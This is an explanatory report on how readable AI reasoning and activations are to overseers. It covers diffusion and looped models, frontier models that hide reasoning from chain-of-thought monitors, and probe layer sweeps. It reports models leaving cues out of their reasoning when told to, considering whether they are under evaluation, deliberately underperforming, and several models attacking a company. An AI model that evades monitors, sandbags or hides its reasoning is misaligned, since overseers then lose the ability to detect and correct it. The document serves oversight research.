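Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 26B A4B, the mixture-of-experts model discussed above. Gemma writes one token at a time and can't change a token once it has written it. DiffusionGemma works on a *canvas* of 256 tokens at once. Engels and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The model reads the prompt once, and the canvas starts out as random tokens.
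2. The model runs all its layers over the canvas and computes, for every position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Each position can draw on every other position, including later ones.
3. It picks a token for each position, keeps the picks it is confident about, and puts new random tokens in the other positions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 48 times, then adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts another.

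The canvas is not all that passes from one round to the next. Each position $i$ also passes on a *self-conditioning vector*,

$$s_i = \sum_v p_{i,v}\, e_v,$$

where $p_{i,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position and $e_v$ is the token's embedding. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is a blend of the two. Someone reading the canvas sees at most one of them, so the model can keep several options open without any sign of it in the text.

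DiffusionGemma's depth, as given earlier, is 608,016 steps (28.6 times Gemma's bound) if the analyst treats what passes between rounds as unreadable, and 23,571 steps (1.1 times) if the analyst treats it as readable. The higher figure is a worst case because it assumes all 48 rounds. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which lowers the multiple to between seven and ten.

### Can people read what passes between rounds?

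Engels and colleagues first tested how much of each vector the model needs. They flattened the probabilities of all candidate tokens below 3%, so that the vector carried information only about the more probable tokens, of which there can be at most 33 at any position. The model did as well as before on benchmarks of coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Keeping only the eight most probable candidates also worked.

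The team next tested whether the surviving candidates were interpretable, using 800 prompts from real chatbot users and comparing each candidate with the finished text. A candidate counted as interpretable if it matched the final token at its own position or within ten positions of it, or was close in meaning to one of those tokens. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of candidates passed even in the first rounds, so the vectors mostly hold predictions of the final text. A smaller share passed under the eight-candidate rule, especially in late rounds, when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are close to noise. That noise can still be a problem for a monitor, since nobody can rule out that it carries reasoning.

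These results support the lower depth figure, but they don't settle the matter because up to 15% of the candidates in early rounds remain unexplained. Engels and colleagues also warn that calling a translated vector "interpretable" could lead people to mistake opaque or deceptive reasoning for something harmless.

They then compared how much a monitor could learn from the two models' reasoning and answers. In some tests, they changed the prompt in a way that altered the model's behaviour and checked whether the monitor could tell why. In others, they used problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and checked whether the monitor could find evidence of one. The results for DiffusionGemma and Gemma were similar. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every test, which would normally make a model harder to monitor, so the comparison may understate how readable it is.

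However, the answers ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma reasons from one canvas to the next in fixed, left-to-right text, as other models do. Nobody has tested whether it is as monitorable when all the reasoning happens inside one canvas, where the extra depth is. A third type of test, for signs of actual misbehaviour, gave no comparison because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it.

A few case studies suggest what such a test might find. In one, Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before explaining. By the fourth round its answer was 9. Over the next three rounds it filled in the explanation further down the canvas, then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The final text shows the answer followed by a justification, but the model wrote part of the justification before it reached that answer.

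In another case, the model had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was necessary to the reasoning but doesn't appear in the final output. A monitor would need the intermediate drafts to detect it, and including every draft would make the monitor's prompts much longer and more expensive.

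Engels and colleagues don't expect these favourable results to carry over automatically to later latent-reasoning models. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors are blends of token embeddings by construction, which tends to make them readable. A different design might not do this. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could also make the vectors harder to read, and a larger canvas would leave room for more reasoning between fixed pieces of text. They want developers to repeat these tests on each new design.

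### Running the same model for longer

DiffusionGemma differs from Gemma in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth. Looped transformers allow a cleaner experiment, because some of them can run the same weights for more or fewer loops. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops in Ouro, a family of small models from ByteDance. The larger model has 48 layers and normally loops over them four times, which amounts to 192 layers of computation per token. The researchers also ran the models with six and eight loops.

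In most of the tasks, the prompt contained a cue in the form of a user's guess, which was the correct answer. A second language model then judged whether the reasoning text admitted to relying on the cue. Some correct answers don't depend on the cue, and the score allows for that. Let $a$ be the share of runs with the cue that reach the right answer, $b$ the share without it, and $m$ the share of correct cued runs that the monitor flags. Then

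$$\text{monitorability} = \min\!\left(\frac{m}{(a-b)/a},\ 1\right).$$

Suppose a model gets a question right in all four runs with the cue and in one of four without it. The cue then explains at least 75% of the successes. If the monitor flags two of the four runs with the cue, the score is 0.5/0.75, or about 67%.

The clearest effects came from stress tests, in which the prompt told the model not to mention the cue. These are the scores of the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, in one such test:

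| Type of question | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, extra loops made little consistent difference. Accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, so a general loss of ability doesn't fully explain the drops. But Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable, though this comparison is noisier because the models also differ in training.

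Extra depth can reduce monitorability, sometimes by a lot, but a looped design doesn't always reduce it. The stress tests measure what a model can leave out on request, which may partly reflect how well it follows instructions. They provide little evidence of how often a model would leave things out unprompted, and results from models this small may not apply to the largest ones.

### Falling monitorability in leading models

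The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of OpenAI's earlier models. When Astra misbehaves, its reasoning contains less evidence of it, and the model has more control over what its reasoning shows. Astra can also do far more without written reasoning, even on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room to reason elsewhere in the output.

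Other groups have measured that last change. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the tasks Astra completes half the time are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several steps in a row, such as chains of look-ups.

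AISI's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, covers models from more than one developer. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In a simulated test, a monitor that saw only actions missed more of the recent models' forbidden actions. ifeng Tech reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges a decline in its Gemini 4 Argon, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. AISI gives no figures for how often models withhold reasoning in ordinary use.

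OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Outsiders can't check this, and Astra is an awkward example because it reportedly uses loops. Raschka thinks it's highly likely that Astra uses them but points out that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would also fit an ordinary model with twice as many layers.

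The best evidence against a purely architectural explanation comes from Astra's training. OpenAI found that the model's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. The layers and loops presumably stayed the same and only the weights changed. Architecture might still have made the increase possible, but it can't explain the difference between earlier and later versions. OpenAI also found that control increased together with the ability to work without written reasoning.

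Training can reduce monitorability in other ways too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces one kind of loss to rewards that don't match what developers want. It also lists causes other researchers have suggested, including pressure from a monitor during training and accidental use of reasoning text in grading. Most of the suggested causes could affect a model of any design.

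### Why this is compatible with a depth bound

Architecture limits how many consecutive steps a model can compute between readable tokens, but training affects how many of those steps the model uses and how many it needs for a given task. In the earlier example of summing eight numbers, a model that adds them one by one needs seven consecutive steps, while one that has learned to add them in pairs needs three. If both models have the same architecture, and it allows only five steps between readable tokens, only the first model has to write down intermediate work.

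The time a student needs to solve a problem doesn't measure how many consecutive steps it requires. A problem may take a person 40 minutes because they have to try many approaches, while a model might try some of them in parallel or recall a result that the student has to derive. A jump from 6 to 40 minutes therefore doesn't imply that the number of consecutive steps rose by a similar factor.

The depth ceiling still seems to matter for long reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. According to ifeng Tech, AISI also thinks monitoring is still useful when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal. This roughly fits the depth argument. But models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning,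 and we can't tell from depth alone how fast that range will grow.

Even when a model has to reason in text, the text may omit information a monitor needs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about the steps a model took from questions about why it gave a certain answer. A model might need text to carry out a long calculation but form its reason for doing the calculation within a single pass. The depth argument is therefore a better reason to expect the calculation to appear in the text than to expect the motive to appear there.

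### What experts expected

Experiments cover only designs that exist, so the evidence on designs that companies may adopt later is largely expert opinion. For *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They combined the interviews with a literature review and their own analysis, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

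The experts' main point of agreement was that today's oversight depends on properties of AI systems that may not last. Models currently reason, store memories and communicate with one another in text, and developers could change any of these. According to the report, chain of thought is the most informative signal at present, and methods for reading a model's internals are not mature enough to replace it. Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest and forthcoming could become a central part of oversight, given enough effort.

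The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace text. AISI warns in its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that one of the strongest sources of oversight would disappear if it did. Engels and colleagues set out the main considerations on each side. Text discards most of what a model has computed, which gives developers a reason to switch. One token from a vocabulary of 250,000 carries at most about 18 bits, while a vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers can hold 32,000. However, models learn to reason in language from the start of their training, and finding something better would probably take a great deal more training.

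Experts who work at AI companies may know about unreleased designs, but their interest in how others see them may also affect their opinions. The report's ratings of likelihood and severity are AISI's own judgements, and the experts don't necessarily endorse all of its recommendations.

Evidence since May gives some support to the forecast's direction and suggests that people underestimated the speed. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they track were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The two reports share several authors, so the team is partly assessing its own forecast. The researchers who estimated Astra's time horizon had earlier made a median prediction that models could pass 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.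 Astra probably passed 7 minutes in 2026 and may have passed 30.

### Advice to developers

Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that growing capability is the dominant threat to oversight, but that other threats are more acute and may be easier to prevent. Developers can choose a model's architecture, and *Loss of Oversight* recommends that they keep reasoning and memory in text where possible.

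The Frontier Model Forum had already taken a similar position in January 2026. Its brief advises companies, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods give as much insight into what a model is doing. The Forum would count the loss of readable reasoning as a significant drawback of a latent-reasoning design, and it suggests that a company might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

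This is a preference, not a prohibition. The brief states that other considerations may override it, and doesn't specify how much capability gain would justify a given loss of legibility. The phrase "all else equal" further weakens the preference, because companies consider these designs when all else isn't equal. When reports about Astra appeared, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if they were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, though the Forum's text, at least, contains no such line.

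Redwood Research's proposal of September 2026 would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. Besides the depth reports described above, it has two main parts:

- Companies would regularly share evidence on how monitorable their models are, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the full results and run experiments of their own.
- They would publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky, what test results would show that such a design is acceptable after all, and how they trade performance against monitorability.

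The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. A company can drop a design more cheaply at the prototype stage than after building a product on it. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough to verify a depth report without showing outside reviewers the architecture.

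The main weakness of depth as a measure is that it doesn't show how well a model uses that depth. To address this, Redwood Research also suggests that companies compare how much a new method improves performance without written reasoning with how much it improves performance overall. If past models gained 8 points without written reasoning for every 10 points overall, a method that adds 6 points without it and only 2 overall would stand out, whether it changed the architecture or the training.

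A separate proposal, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), breaks successful monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and assigns an indicator to each. When several indicators signal trouble, the earliest in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. This could help distinguish an architectural problem from a weak monitor, which a single score would not do.

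### The case for less readable designs

The main argument for designs with more hidden computation is that they may deliver the same performance for less money. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Making a model's reasoning less visible can also make it harder for competitors to train their own models on it.

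The savings from looping vary considerably with the design. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. Compared with a model of 44 separate layers, it needs about half the memory for the weights of those layers, but about as much computation and as much memory for past tokens. In a study of a more flexible looped design, the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size. The looped one often did better at larger sizes, though several results were very close at the largest training budget. These results suggest that looping is useful, but not that a company would fall hopelessly behind without it.

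There is also a safety argument for being flexible about architecture. If monitorability is falling anyway because models need less text, refusing a better architecture protects less than it first appears to. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional layer. A readable design also isn't necessarily safer. The Forum gives the example of process supervision, which trains models on their reasoning steps and could improve safety even if it made the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

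But chain-of-thought monitoring is hard to replace. In a post quoted by The Stack, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it "has no good substitute now". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

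That concern is easier to act on if a policy distinguishes between kinds of hidden computation. The gain in efficiency might justify looping a model twice, as long as its depth doesn't build up from token to token. But if a model replaces its chain of thought with vectors, its long reasoning no longer has to appear in text people can read. A policy could reasonably require a developer who wants such a model to show first that the vectors can be reduced to something people can read without making the model worse. Engels and colleagues tried to show this for DiffusionGemma.

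## Which layers carry a readable signal

As models do more without writing out their reasoning, overseers have more reason to read activations. Most probes read the residual stream after a single layer. Researchers usually choose that layer with a *layer sweep*, in which they train the same kind of probe at every layer (or every few layers), test each one on held-out examples, and keep the best.

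### Two sweeps of one model

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, and had another model write about 8,000 training examples. To compare layers, they trained probes on four-fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest, rotating which fifth was held out. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then fell slowly, so it hardly matters that they used layer 31, which had done best in an earlier comparison.

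The finished probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six other datasets. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sweep didn't use those datasets, so the choice of layer can't have inflated the score. But the best layer for artificial examples may not be the best one for real conversations.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested the same model's layers for a signal of a different property, whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. For each of six training datasets, they built a probe at each of the 80 layers and kept the best one. Of these six probes, the four best came from layers 23 and 24 and scored from 0.794 to 0.829. The weakest came from layer 71 and scored 0.642.

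Nguyen and colleagues take the low score at layer 71 as further evidence that earlier layers encode the distinction more clearly. This is weak evidence, because no other layer did better with the same training data. The data probably explain the low score more than the depth does. The researchers also chose layers and reported scores on the same benchmark, which favours layers that did well by chance. Chance can't explain most of the result, though, because a random direction scored 0.517 and guessing from prompt length scored 0.584.

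The best layers for the two properties were about 38% and 30% of the way through the same model, so a good layer for one probe may not be the best for another.

A sweep also shows only where a property can be read. When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on purpose on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

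### The search for safety layers

In 2024, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reported that a small band of consecutive middle layers is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The method compares the model's vectors for pairs of prompts at each layer by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the first layers, a harmless and a malicious prompt look as similar as two harmless ones, but in the middle layers they become less similar than the harmless pair.

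To find the edges of the band, the researchers scaled up the weights of a group of layers and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If adding a layer to the group increased these refusals, they counted that layer as part of the band. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Baek's university slides on the paper, lists the bands as layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. The available versions of these models without safety training showed no such gap, which suggests that safety training creates it.

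Another 2024 paper, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, found that simple classifiers can already separate malicious from normal inputs in early layers. The two findings are compatible because cosine similarity can miss a distinction that a classifier detects. For example, if the vector for a harmless prompt is (10, 1) and the vector for a harmful one is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a classifier that uses only the second number separates them perfectly. The middle-layer gap may therefore show where the distinction becomes large rather than where it first appears.

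Later tests support the gap better than the exact band. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the gap in every safety-trained model tested. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, found it with ten different datasets. But they couldn't reproduce the refusal test, and they couldn't identify a unique set of layers across three datasets.

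Li and colleagues also tested three methods that look for safety in individual weights or neurons. They ran each method on ten datasets and divided the number of components found on all ten by the number found on at least one. For most models this overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72, far more than chance would give, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing. But many of the shared components also served ordinary tasks. For neurons in Llama 3 8B, the overlap fell from 0.58 to 0.19 after the researchers removed those that also mattered for harmless requests. They suggest that safety may be spread out, that its boundary may be vague, or that other neurons may take over when someone freezes the ones a method has found.

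Recent work points towards a signal spread over many layers, with the strongest readings in the middle and later ones:

- *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trained a harmfulness probe at each layer. The best were in the middle, at about 79%, and beat the last layer. Combining neurons from several layers added another 8 points.
- *Tripwire* (2026) looked for neurons associated with safety and found almost none in early layers. They peaked in layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models, but most were in layers 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B.
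- *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) ranked layers by how sensitive safety was to disturbing them. The second and third layers were often close to the first, and different layers held complementary information.
- *DANGERLENS* (2026) compared models that behaved alike but differed in whether they had prior exposure to hazardous material. The internal difference was near zero at the first layer and strongest between 45% and 90% of the way through. The peak was near the midpoint in a 4B model and later in models of 0.5B and 7B.

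Even when a signal is spread across layers, some layers can affect behaviour more than others. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied a model that skips layers to save computation, and restored one skipped layer at a time on prompts designed to get around its safety training. The effect depended heavily on which layer was restored and when. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its answer left the rate of harmful responses at 50.0%, but also restoring it while the model read the prompt cut the rate to 21.9%. Someone monitoring this model would need to know which layers it had run for a given token, just as they would need to know which experts had run in a mixture-of-experts model.

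### Separating a signal from the model's confidence

All these studies measure how well a probe performs, but a probe can perform well by using information that is easier to get elsewhere. For example, a probe that predicts a model's mistakes may only detect that the model is unsure, which its output probabilities already show. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tries to measure what a middle layer adds. The paper makes the most direct claim so far that a model's design determines whether there is a signal for a probe to read.

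The raw material is the *loss* on each token, $\ell_i = -\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A simple linear regression predicts this loss from two numbers. One is the model's confidence $\hat p_{\max,i}$, the highest probability it gave to any token. The other is the activation norm $\|h_i\|$, the length of the residual-stream vector at the layer under study. The probe's target is whether the true loss exceeds the prediction:

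$$y_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \ell_i - \hat\ell_i > 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0.$$

Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 in two places. In the first, that token is correct, and the loss is 0.11. In the second, it is wrong and the correct token had a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 3.9. If the norms are also equal, the regression predicts the same loss for both, say 0.5. The first token gets the label 0 and the second gets 1. Since confidence and norms are the same in both places, a probe that distinguishes them must be using other information.

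Carmichael then scores the probe with a *partial correlation*. This starts by replacing the probe's scores, the losses and the two control variables with their ranks. It then removes from the first two whatever a linear fit on the controls can explain, and correlates what remains:

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{s\mid c},\ r_{\ell\mid c}\big), \qquad r_{x\mid c} = x - C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top x.$$

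Here $s$ is the probe's score, $\ell$ is the loss, and $C$ holds the ranked controls and a constant. A value of zero means the probe adds nothing to what confidence and norm already predict. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the ordinary rank correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514, and the partial correlation was 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60% of the correlation on average. Without such controls, a probe that seems to predict errors may mostly be measuring confidence.

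A further control tests whether the information is still present in the final layer. Carmichael trains a small neural network to predict the loss from that layer's activations and adds its predictions to the list of controls. If the resulting correlation, $r_{\mathrm{OC}}$, is above zero, the middle-layer probe reads something that this network didn't recover from the final layer. For the smallest GPT-2 model, $r_{\mathrm{OC}}$ was 0.140.

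Carmichael calls a model's partial correlation its *observability* and treats values of 0.15 or less as a collapse and values of about 0.21 or more as healthy. These cut-offs depend on the controls used. Adding a control for the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.240 to 0.103. Pythia 410M, a collapsed model, had about the same score without this extra control. So an overseer who looks beyond the top probability can get part of the probe's signal from the output.

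### Nine Pythia models

The central experiment uses Pythia, a set of models built for research on training. They have the same tokenizer, kind of optimiser and, apart from one run, training text, but differ in size and shape. For each model, Carmichael swept the layers with one random seed, picked a few candidates, and chose among them using seven new seeds.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Width | Partial correlation | $r_{\mathrm{OC}}$ |
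|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| **Pythia 410M** | **24** | **16** | **1,024** | **0.105** | **0.043** |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| **Pythia 1.4B** | **24** | **16** | **2,048** | **0.106** | **0.003** |
| **Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated text** | **24** | **16** | **2,048** | **0.100** | **−0.012** |
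| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads (in bold) all score about 0.10, and the other six score from 0.21 to 0.38. Size alone doesn't explain the split, because a 1B model in the higher-scoring group falls between two of the low-scoring models in size. Scores also don't decline steadily with depth, since the models with 32 and 36 layers are in the higher-scoring group.

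In the collapsed models, the score is flat from the first layer to the last, so probing a different layer would not recover the signal. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, also recovered little, scoring at most 0.172 on the collapsed Pythia models that Carmichael tested this way. The small remaining signal seems to be real, because probes trained on shuffled labels scored about zero on Pythia 1.4B.

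### How training loses the signal

Pythia's developers saved copies of the models during training, so Carmichael could repeat the measurement at ten points. The comparison uses the 1B and 1.4B models, which have the same width.

| Training step | 1B: partial correlation | 1B: perplexity | 1.4B: partial correlation | 1.4B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,424.9 | 0.297 | 1,660.9 |
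| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139.4 | 0.314 | 136.3 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 32.3 | 0.156 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

Both models have a readable signal early on, and both have lost it by step 16,000. The 1B model recovers it, but the 1.4B model does so only briefly, at step 64,000, and ends with almost no signal beyond what the final layer offers. Yet the 1.4B model's perplexity keeps falling, and it finishes as the better predictor. A developer who watched only perplexity would have no warning that a monitor was losing its signal.

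The early signal may differ from the later one. At step 256, the models' perplexity is above 1,400, so they can barely predict text. Many of their errors probably come from rare words, and a probe could predict those errors without detecting anything subtle. The later checkpoints, where the models are competent, provide stronger evidence that training erases a useful signal.

The measure is also unsteady across those later checkpoints. Between steps 32,000 and 128,000, the 1.4B model's score rises from 0.113 to 0.214 and falls back to 0.125. These swings are about as large as the final gap between the 1.4B model and the weakest healthy one. Both models would have counted as collapsed if training had stopped at step 16,000, and as healthy if it had stopped at step 64,000.

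### Other model families

Carmichael applied the same method to models from other developers, which differ in training as well as shape. The table lists the best layer for eight of these models, along with its position as a share of the model's depth.

| Model | Best layer | Partial correlation | $r_{\mathrm{OC}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 25 (69%) | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 (0%) | 0.091 | 0.031 |
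| Mistral 7B | 22 (69%) | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 (3%) | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 (81%) | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17 (53%) | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11 (42%) | 0.216 | 0.161 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 (18%) | 0.191 | 0.059 |

At about the same size, Qwen 2.5 3B scores nearly three times as high as Llama 3.2 3B, and the worst of its seven probes scores higher than the best of Llama's. Within the Llama family, the signal is strong at 1B and nearly gone at 3B and 8B. The Qwen 2.5 models stay between 0.21 and 0.28 at sizes from 0.5B to 32B parameters.

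Where there is a signal, the best layer lies anywhere from 18% to 81% of the way through the model, so an overseer can't safely copy a layer number, or even a relative depth, from one model to another. (The positions for the two collapsed Llama models mean little, because their profiles are flat.) Sweeping every few layers, as McKenzie and colleagues did for two smaller models, probably loses little, because the three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in the models for which Carmichael reports the comparison.

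### Does architecture determine observability?

Taken literally, the paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, yet one scores 0.313 and the other 0.093. GPT-2 Medium has the same shape as the collapsed Pythia 410M (24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024) but scores 0.290. If shape alone determined observability, the models in each pair would have similar scores. Carmichael acknowledges that no tested shape collapses under every training recipe, and makes the narrower claim that shape decides the outcome when the recipe is fixed.

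The evidence for the narrower claim comes from Pythia, where the models with 24 layers are exactly the ones with 16 heads. The experiment therefore can't show whether the depth, the number of heads or their combination matters. The learning rate and batch size also change with model size, so the training recipe isn't completely fixed.

So few configurations collapse that coincidence is hard to rule out. Without the deduplicated run, there are 28 ways to choose two of the eight Pythia models, and the two lowest scores belong to the two models with 24 layers and 16 heads. Carmichael reports the probability of this as 1 in 28, or 0.036, which is correct if this shape was singled out in advance. But the 2.8B and 6.9B models also have matching numbers of layers and heads, and a collapse of that pair would have looked just as striking. The chance that the two lowest scores fall on either matching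 pair is 2 in 28, or about 0.07. The deduplicated run strengthens the case, but it repeats a shape that had already collapsed. Several runs of each shape would be more convincing, since the 1.4B model's scores swing so much during training.

A probe can also fail when a signal is present. When Carmichael trained probes directly on ordinary web text, they failed on most models. The Mistral 7B probe scored −0.010, but a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.155 on the same web text, so the direct probe had missed a signal that was there. The flat profiles and the stronger probes make a missed signal a less likely explanation for the collapsed models, but they don't exclude it.

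The practical loss from a collapse looks small so far. Carmichael let the probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens, then counted the errors (tokens with above-median loss) that only the probe caught. These made up 13.0% of errors in the healthy Qwen 2.5 7B and 12.0% in the collapsed Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest GPT-2 model they made up 14.9%, compared with 13.0% if tokens were flagged at random. On question-answering tasks, the share was between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of nine cases, but without a random baseline for those tasks we can't tell whether that beats chance. On confidently stated falsehoods, the probes performed close to chance.

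For oversight, the biggest limitation is that Carmichael's measure targets prediction error on Wikipedia text, which isn't a safety property. A model that loses this signal can still carry others. The signal has collapsed in Llama 3.1 8B by that measure, but the high-stakes probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on the model's instruction-tuned version scored 0.887, not far below the 0.916 they got from the 70B model. Whether a request is high-stakes depends on the text the model reads, while the unexplained part of a prediction error is a subtler fact about the model's own computation, so a design could preserve one signal and lose the other.

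So there is good reason to repeat a sweep for each new model and after further training, but not yet to choose or avoid a particular number of layers or heads to make monitoring easier. Testing the claim properly would require training models that differ only in depth or only in number of heads, and training each one several times. Carmichael proposes varying one factor at a time, and suggests applying the same method to targets such as deception and whether a refusal is appropriate. Nobody yet knows whether those signals would collapse in the same models.

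## What routing reveals in mixture-of-experts models

The layer sweeps in the previous section read the residual stream, where the outputs of many components add up. In a mixture-of-experts model, an overseer can also look at the neurons inside each expert and the scores the router uses to choose experts. If each expert did a narrow, recognisable job, an overseer could learn a lot from which ones ran, and a safety monitor might need only the router's scores. The model already computes these scores, and there are at most a few hundred per layer.

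### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite at right angles.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can represent them as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When a text contains only B, a reading along A's direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. The network can still work well despite this interference as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But an overseer who watches the first neuron will see its activation change for all three concepts.

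Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Two concepts whose directions are at right angles don't interfere with each other, but if those directions run diagonally between the neurons' axes, each neuron still responds to both.

*k-sparse probing* measures how many neurons a probe needs to recognise a concept. For each neuron $j$, with activation $h_j$, researchers compare its average activation on examples that have the concept ($y=1$) and examples that don't ($y=0$):

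$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|.$$

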